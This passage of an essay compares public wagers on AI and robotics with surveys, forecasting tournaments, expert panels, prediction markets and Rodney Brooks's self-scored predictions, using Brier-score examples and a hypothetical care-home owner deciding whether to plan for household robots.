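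### Which bets get into the record

People usually hear about a bet because someone famous made it or the result was surprising. Yudkowsky's AlphaGo bet is recorded in a comment he wrote to explain a joke about his bad luck. Someone who bet a colleague in 2015 that there would be no household robot by 2020, and won, had little reason to write about it. The table therefore probably includes too few of the unsurprising bets that doubters won.

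Offers that nobody accepted are missing as well. Marcus would very likely have won the bet he offered Musk in 2024, and Robin Hanson would have won the 1991 bet on a house-cleaning robot that he turned down. Adding these two would take the doubters from two wins in six to four in eight, with one of the new wins about a robot. But the missing bets don't all favour doubters. Barnett and Besiroglu offered theirs to anyone who believed in short timelines, and Barnett was later surprised that so few people had wanted to take his money.

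Most disagreements never lead to an offer of a bet. Yudkowsky had named several events that he thought more likely on Christiano's view of the future than on his own, such as the world economy doubling within four years, or somebody spending $10 trillion to train one AI model. They couldn't find a clean bet among these that would pay out while money still mattered. They settled on theorem proving, a field in which Christiano had never worked, and he admitted that it had little bearing on their deeper dispute about whether progress would be continuous. Questions on which everyone agrees don't produce bets either. If nearly all researchers correctly expect robots to keep dropping plates next year, nobody will bet on it, and they will get no credit for being right.

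Counting results early also favors believers, because they can win as soon as the predicted event happens, while doubters usually have to wait for the deadline. Suppose people made ten bets with eight-year deadlines at the start of 2022, and five of the predicted events will happen, spread evenly over the eight years. By the end of 2026, about three will have happened, so believers will lead by three to nothing, even though each side will eventually win five.

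This can't explain the doubters' four losses in the table, because those bets have all reached at least their first deadline. But it would skew the count if someone added Caplan's exam bet as a fifth loss and left out Atwood's bet on cars, which Atwood can't win before 2030 however little progress there is.

Caplan's bet with Yudkowsky on whether AI will end the world by 2030 has the opposite bias, because if Yudkowsky is right, nobody will be left to record the result.

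## Wagers compared with surveys, forecasting tournaments and markets

The best-known public wagers on machine abilities have produced six results since 1968. One forecasting tournament that began in 2022 had produced 38 results by 2025. Its participants had to state probabilities, which bettors rarely do.

No method offers everything a planner needs from a forecast. For example, the owner of a care home who is deciding whether to plan for robots needs a probability that changes with the news. It should come from forecasters who have a record on many questions and a reason to be honest, and somebody must be able to tell afterwards whether they were right.

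| Method | Probability | Questions | Updates | Reason to be honest | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wager | Only a limit, from the odds | Usually one | None | Money and reputation | The bettors or a judge |
| Survey | Yes, or a date | Dozens | When somebody repeats it | Little | Often nobody |
| Tournament or panel | Yes | Dozens or more | In rounds | A score | The organisers |
| Market or forecasting site | Yes | Many | At any time | Money, play money or points | The site or the question's creator |
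| Dated personal prediction | Rarely | Dozens | When the forecaster chooses | Reputation | Usually the forecaster |

### One bet against fifty questions

Suppose Ann and Ben forecast 50 unrelated events, each of which has a 70% chance of happening. Ann says 70% every time and Ben says 50%. If they bet on one event at odds between their two forecasts, Ann loses 30% of the time, although she is the better forecaster.

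They could instead compare Brier scores. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. Ann can expect a score of 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21, while Ben always gets 0.25. Over 50 questions, Ann beats Ben if at least 31 of the events happen, and the chance of that is 92%. Ben beats her about 5% of the time, and otherwise they tie.

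Fifty questions, unlike a single result, can also show whether a forecaster is calibrated, meaning that the events she calls 70% likely happen about 70% of the time.

Brier scores reward honesty too. If a forecaster believes the probability is *p* but reports *q*, her expected score is *p*(1 − *p*) + (*q* − *p*)², which is lowest when *q* equals *p*. Exaggerating 70% to 91% would worsen her expected score by 0.044. A bettor never has to state her probability this exactly.

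AI questions are usually related, though, because faster progress than expected affects many of them in the same way. If Ann and Ben's 50 events came in ten groups of five, and the events in each group either all happened or all didn't, Ann would beat Ben only 65% of the time, and Ben would beat her 15% of the time. A tournament with 50 questions on language models may therefore be a weaker test of its forecasters than one with 50 unrelated questions, and a very poor test of how well they understand robots.

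### What AI researchers expected

The largest survey of AI researchers took place in autumn 2023, and its forecasts are now mostly of historical interest. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports answers from 2,778 people who had published at six leading AI venues. Respondents estimated when each of 39 tasks would become feasible, meaning that one of the best-resourced labs could do it within a year if it chose to. Each respondent considered four tasks, so each task got about 250 estimates.

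Four of the tasks needed a robot:

- fold laundry as well and as fast as the median clothing-shop employee
- beat the fastest human runners over 5 kilometres of city streets, on two legs
- build any LEGO set from its instructions, without specialised hardware
- install the electrical wiring in a new home

The researchers gave the wiring an even chance of becoming feasible within 17 years, or by about 2040. They expected the other three within ten years.

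They thought mathematics would take longer than any of these. They gave AI an even chance of solving a long-standing open problem, chosen from a list and without further human input, within 27 years, the longest wait of all 39 tasks. OpenAI's models did almost exactly this in October 2026, when they solved 90 problems from a list of 500, so the survey's date was about 24 years too late. The even-chance date for routinely proving theorems fit for the top journals was 22 years away. It is less clear that AI can do this yet, since it must also think up the theorems.

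No published test has shown a robot folding laundry as well as a shop employee, and the robots that Figure and Physical Intelligence tested in 2026 still failed at least one time in five. The researchers may still be right about laundry, but they badly misjudged the order in which robots would master the tasks. The road race is weaker evidence about housework than laundry folding is, because a robot could win the race without being able to pick up a cup.

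*Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports an older survey, from 2019, that asked researchers about laundry, LEGO and IKEA furniture. The median forecast for an even chance of success was ten years for laundry (about 2029), nine for LEGO and five and a half for IKEA furniture. Only 17 to 20 people answered each question, and their answers for LEGO ranged from two years to a hundred. Such forecasts are also hard to mark as wrong, since an even chance by 2029 is consistent with the event happening by then or not.

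Small changes in wording can shift a survey's answers more than years of progress do. Grace and colleagues asked researchers when machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people. Half were asked how likely this was by given years, and the other half were asked in which year it would reach given probabilities. The first group put a 50% chance 34 years away, and the second group put it 17 years away.

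The combined forecast was 2047 for all tasks but 2116 for all occupations, even though occupations consist of tasks. Grace and colleagues suggest a possible explanation, which is that people think of physical work when they hear "occupations" but not when they hear "tasks". If so, much of the 69-year gap reflects forecasts about robots, which the questions did not directly ask for.

The researchers surveyed had little incentive to think hard about their answers. Participants got $50 whatever they answered, and the median time for the whole survey was about 16 minutes. Only 15% of the people contacted replied, though a comparison with those who didn't reply found no sign of a strong bias. The survey covered a wider range of tasks than any wager can. It asked the same people about laundry and theorems, so we can now see that they were wrong about which would come first.

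### A tournament that underestimated AI

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make forecasts more accurate, brought together 169 subject experts and superforecasters in 2022 for its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. They answered 172 questions on AI, climate, nuclear weapons and disease. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk* reviews the first 38 to resolve. On AI, both groups expected much less than happened:

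| Outcome | Superforecasters' probability | Experts' probability |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold at the Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky had bet on nearly the same Olympiad question. Christiano, who lost, gave a probability of 8%, which was about as accurate as the experts' forecast and more than three times as high as the superforecasters'. Yudkowsky's 16% was more accurate than either group's forecast. A forecast of 50% would have beaten them all, with a Brier score (where lower is better) of 0.25, against about 0.71 for Yudkowsky and 0.95 for the superforecasters. A single question can't show that people who bet forecast better than people in tournaments.

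The two groups were about equally accurate over all 38 questions, because the tournament covered more than AI. Both groups overestimated progress in green technology. For example, the experts' median forecast for carbon dioxide captured directly from the air in 2024 was 0.60 million tonnes, but the actual figure was 0.01 million. If the institute had asked only about AI, it might have concluded that its forecasters underestimate technology in general.

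Individual forecasters did not beat two simple rules, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. The median of all the forecasts was about one standard deviation better than the typical individual, but it didn't beat the trend rule either. This is a serious point against wagers as a source of forecasts. A wager brings together two people because they disagree, often from opposite ends of the range of forecasts, and it contains nothing like a median.

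The tournament shared some of the limits of wagers. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that four months of discussion barely changed either side's views on the long-term risks, although participants had incentives to share their best arguments. They also found that accuracy on the short-term questions did not correlate with views on those risks. Winning a bet about next year's AI likewise gives someone little basis for claiming authority about 2100.

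Some of the tournament's questions resemble wagers. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by 2030 that AGI exists. The superforecasters gave that a 1% chance and the experts 9%. Unlike Marcus and Brundage, the tournament named a judge in advance, but the result depends entirely on his opinion.

### An expert panel on robotaxis and home robots

The institute now also runs a panel that answers new questions every month for three years. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports its first results. More than 330 experts take part, along with members of the public and 60 superforecasters. The experts disagree a great deal. Their disagreement accounts for about half the variation in their forecasts, and each expert's own uncertainty accounts for the other half.

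An early question was what share of American ride-hailing trips Level 4 cars would provide in 2027 and 2030. The share was 0.27% at the end of 2024. Dan Mayland, a forecaster who also helps run the panel, assumed it would roughly double every year, as he explains in the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*. That gives 0.27% × 2³ = 2.2% in 2027 and 0.27% × 2⁶ = 17.3% in 2030. The experts' median for 2027 was 7.3%, which amounts to tripling every year. Mayland thought they had given too little weight to regulation and to the work of expanding city by city.

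The 2027 answer isn't in yet. Unlike Marcus's robotaxi bet with Nathan Young, the question measures how much driving the cars do.

Even a carefully written question can fail to measure what it was meant to. The panel also forecast whether AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems, seven famous mathematics problems that include the Riemann hypothesis. The question resolves yes only if the Clay Mathematics Institute accepts the solution, and its rules require a two-year wait after publication. Mayland noticed this and gave only 2% for 2027. Claude's proof of the Riemann hypothesis came in November 2026, so the answer would seem to be yes, but Mayland will almost certainly get an excellent score.

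For 2030, Mayland gave a probability of 40% and the median expert gave 20.4%. The same rule could count against those forecasts, because the Clay institute took seven years to recognise the only earlier solution. A bettor who lost money this way would call it a technicality, but tournament forecasters learn to look for such rules, and their scores partly measure how well they spot them.

Regular rounds are the panel's main advantage over a one-off survey. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports that in the spring 2026 round, the median expert expected AI to complete 3.4-hour software tasks 80% of the time by the end of the year. The measured figure was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April. On 8 May METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a new Anthropic model, so most of the increase the experts expected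 by the end of the year had happened within 18 days. The experts can revise their forecast in a later round, whereas Christiano had to keep his 8% until he lost.

In the same round, the panel forecast when AGI would arrive. The median answer was 2050, assuming AGI arrives this century. Because the definition covered only non-physical work, much like Marcus and Brundage's, a care home can't infer much about robots from that date. The panel has also held a round on robotics, but its best-known statement about home robots comes from an earlier question and isn't really a forecast.

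That question described three scenarios for the end of 2030, with slow, moderate and rapid progress. Even in the slow one, household robots make coffee and load dishwashers. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's* (2025) objects to this starting point. The objection is a good one, since anyone who expected no such robots had no scenario to choose. The panel's answers therefore don't show how many members doubt that such robots will exist by 2030.

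The post also described a mistake in how the institute reported the answers. The question had asked what percentage of panellists would later pick each scenario as the best match, but the report presented the answers as the scenarios' probabilities. The two can be very different, since an expert might be certain that progress will be moderate and still expect 23% of the other panellists to call it rapid. Commenters on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* thank the institute for correcting both the announcement and the report.

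### Markets and forecasting sites

Forecasting sites have the most questions about robots, and several of those questions have clearer terms than any wager. Metaculus' *Before 2030, will a commercially available, general-purpose robot capable of learning new* asks about robots that learn tasks from video and sell for under $20,000. In July 2026, its 112 forecasters gave that a 74% chance. Their reasons included cheap Chinese manufacturing and progress in research labs. Another reason listed for a higher forecast was uncertainty about the resolution criteria, presumably because some forecasters think a generous judge would accept a mediocre robot.

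Manifold has a market on Marcus's prediction that in 2029 humanoid home robots over five feet tall will still be demonstrations and not in widespread release. In March 2026, traders gave the prediction a 32% chance of being right, but the market covers nine predictions and had attracted only a few hundred units of play money. Its creator defended its loose criteria by saying "it's just internet points".

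Forecasters rated Marcus's chances very differently from one wager to another. In January 2025 Metaculus forecasters gave him an 83% chance of beating Brundage. They also gave a 96% chance that AI would do more than two of the five tasks in his 2022 letter to Musk before 2030, which would have lost him that bet if Musk had accepted it. The two forecasts are compatible, because Brundage needs AI to do eight tasks out of ten and has two years less. But a newspaper that cited only one of them could have reported that the experts were for Marcus or against him, depending on which it chose.

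Neither figure is much evidence about robots, since AI could decide both bets without a robot. Both figures are also nearly two years old and predate all of 2026's results in mathematics, so they are not reliable as current odds.

The reliability of a market price or median forecast depends on how many people keep it up to date. If one of the eight Metaculus forecasters on Marcus's bet with Young had given Marcus a 10% chance of winning instead of 66%, the average would have dropped by seven percentage points. People can update their forecasts on these sites at any time, but they often don't on questions with few participants.

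### Rodney Brooks's scorecard

Rodney Brooks published a list of dated predictions on 1 January 2018 and promised to score them every year until 2050, when he will be 95. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, Brooks (2026) judged that the predictions had held up well but had been "a little too optimistic", although many readers in 2018 had thought him gloomy.

Later that year, Brooks, in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, settled seven more of them ahead of their dates. His main predictions about robots are these:

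- **Dexterous hands:** generally available no earlier than 2030, and by 2040
- **A robot that can get around almost any American home:** a lab demonstration no earlier than 2026, an expensive product no earlier than 2030 and an affordable one no earlier than 2035
- **A robot that helps elderly people with several tasks, such as washing and getting out of bed:** no earlier than 2028
- **A robot that carries a package from the van to inside the front door:** a lab demonstration no earlier than 2025 and real use no earlier than 2028

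Brooks has already marked the 2028 dates for elder care and deliveries as correct, because he had seen no solid demonstration of even one elder-care task and no plausible demonstration of the delivery. That judgment seems safe, and the elder-care forecast is probably the most useful one in this section for the owner of the care home.

But "no earlier than 2028" is equally right whether the robot arrives in 2028 or 2100. Brooks admits that he was far too optimistic about funding for elder-care research and that the robot is much further away than 2028, yet the prediction counts as a success. He also gave no probabilities, so readers can't tell whether he thought a robot in 2027 had a 1% or 30% chance, and nobody can calculate his Brier score. His record shows that he rarely predicts things will arrive later than they do, which is useful to know when robot companies promise them in two years.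 It is weaker evidence of how well he can predict when they will arrive.

He also judges his own predictions. He uses the category "hemming and hawing" for achievements that look real but involve hidden human help. He puts Waymo there because remote staff can give its cars instructions, so he still claims to have been right about driverless taxis, though a passenger might well disagree. To his credit, he relaxed the rule against human help for his prediction that 50 big American cities would not have driverless taxis before 2028, and he expects to be right even if Waymo counts.

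Some of his judgments become outdated quickly. In mid-2026 he wrote that no lab had demonstrated a robot that could get around real homes, and that the "homes" in humanoid videos were film sets with wide walkways. In September, Figure tested its robots in 30 rented homes rather than on film sets, though the test doesn't prove that they can cope with steps and clutter in almost any home.

Brooks has two main reasons for his late dates. He argues in *Parallels between Generative AI and Humanoid Robots* that physical machines take decades to get from a demonstration to wide use. He first rode in a self-driving Waymo car on a freeway in 2012, and thirteen years later he could take one in only a few cities. He also argues, in *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*, that human hands depend on a rich sense of touch, which robots can't learn from videos of people working.

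As an illustration, Brooks cited the fifteen household tasks set by Benjie Holson, who works with him at Robust.AI. Physical Intelligence quickly succeeded at most of them, which is evidence against the argument about touch, at least for those tasks, but not against the argument about slow deployment. Brooks's newest prediction is that the dexterity of robots in real use will "remain pathetic compared to human hands beyond 2036". A bet on a list of tasks like Holson's would be easy to settle, but a bet on the word "pathetic" would be impossible to settle.

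Marcus also grades himself in *Six or seven predictions for AI 2026*, counting 16 of his 17 "high confidence" predictions for 2025 as correct. That is excellent calibration if "high confidence" means about 95%, but he doesn't give a number. For 2026 he predicted that domestic robots such as Optimus and Figure's would be "all demo and very little product". He looks likely to be right, since Figure still doesn't sell its humanoid to households, though "very little" would allow for some sales.

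### One robot question, several answers

Suppose the owner of the care home asks whether, by the end of 2029, a robot will be able to do ordinary housework in a home it has never seen. No method has put exactly that question. These are the closest:

| Source | What the robot must do | Date | Answer | When given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marcus's offer to Musk | Cook in an arbitrary kitchen | End of 2029 | None for the cook alone | May 2022 |
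| *Forecasting AI Progress* | Fold laundry | About 2029 | 50% | 2019 |
| Grace and colleagues | Fold laundry like a shop employee | By 2033 | At least 50% | Autumn 2023 |
| Forecasting Research Institute's panel | Make coffee and load dishwashers | End of 2030 | Assumed, even with slow progress | 2025 |
| Metaculus | Cook reliably, near professional speed | Before 2030 | 26% | July 2025 |
| Manifold | Do five kinds of chore in various homes | Before 2030 | 49% | December 2025 |
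| Metaculus | Learn from video and cost under $20,000 | Before 2030 | 74% | July 2026 |
| Brooks | Get around almost any American home, as an expensive product | Not before 2030 | No probability | January 2018 |

The answers from the two forecasting sites range from 26% to 74%, but they don't necessarily conflict. The cook has to be faster and more reliable than the household robot. The robot under $20,000 has to be on sale and able to learn, which is much easier than being good at housework. Forecasters could consistently believe that affordable robots will probably arrive before 2030, have an even chance of being useful for chores, and probably won't be competent cooks. Part of the range may also come from when the forecasts were made, since the higher ones are newer.

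Brooks's forecast is the hardest to reconcile with the others. He predicts that no product will be able to get around almost any home before 2030, while Manifold's traders put about even odds on a robot that does chores in a variety of homes by then. A robot that worked only in tidy, single-storey homes could meet the traders' description without contradicting Brooks. Unless the traders have such a robot in mind, they disagree with him, and a bet between Brooks and one of them would be worth having.

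The owner should assume that by 2030 a robot might fetch things and fold towels, slowly and with mistakes. She should not count on one to cook dinner, and even less on one to lift a resident out of bed. She would learn almost none of this from the wagers, because Marcus's offer gives no probability for a robot that can cook, and no settled bet was about a robot alone.

### What a wager adds when a market exists

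Robin Hanson preferred open markets to two-person bets from the start, and the robot forecasts mostly support him. In January 2025, anyone could see on Metaculus that Brundage was the underdog, while someone who saw only his ten-to-one odds might have thought success was nearly certain. A forecasting site can also add a question about any part of the bet in a few minutes.

Defenders of wagers can reply, with some truth, that wagers supply forecasting sites with questions. Metaculus has a series based on Long Bets, including a question on whether Tesla will be the first company with a million Level 4 cars by 2037 and another that repeats an old bet on driverless cars in Las Vegas. Both of Marcus's accepted bets have their own questions, as does Kurzweil's bet with Kapor. The Metaculus question on a robot cook exists because Marcus included one in his letter to Musk.

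Matthew Barnett had to add nearly all the exact terms when he turned Marcus's letter into a Metaculus question. The wager gave him a subject and a reason for people to care about it. Barnett's own bet on dishwashing was much more precise, so bettors can write good terms, but forecasting sites also get questions from elsewhere. For example, Manifold's *Share of US work hours assisted by AI in 2030* copies a question from the expert panel and includes the panel's median forecast of 18%.

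The sites can't easily supply a named person who loses something when a forecast is wrong. If a robot cook arrives in 2029, the 302 people behind the 26% forecast will each lose a few points, and hardly anyone will know who they were. Brundage, by contrast, will publicly lose $20,000 if he loses his bet. Having a named person at risk matters most when that person's public claims influence others, as with the heads of robot companies, but they have so far avoided such bets.

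The two methods also work well together. Two people who wanted to bet on the test in 59 kitchens could start from the 26% estimate for a robot cook, which gives fair odds of about three to one against the robot. They would then have to adjust those odds, because their test gives the robot more time per dish but requires far more kitchens and a robot that anyone can buy. A forecasting site could open a question on their bet the same day, and everyone else could follow how the estimated probability changed as new robots came out.
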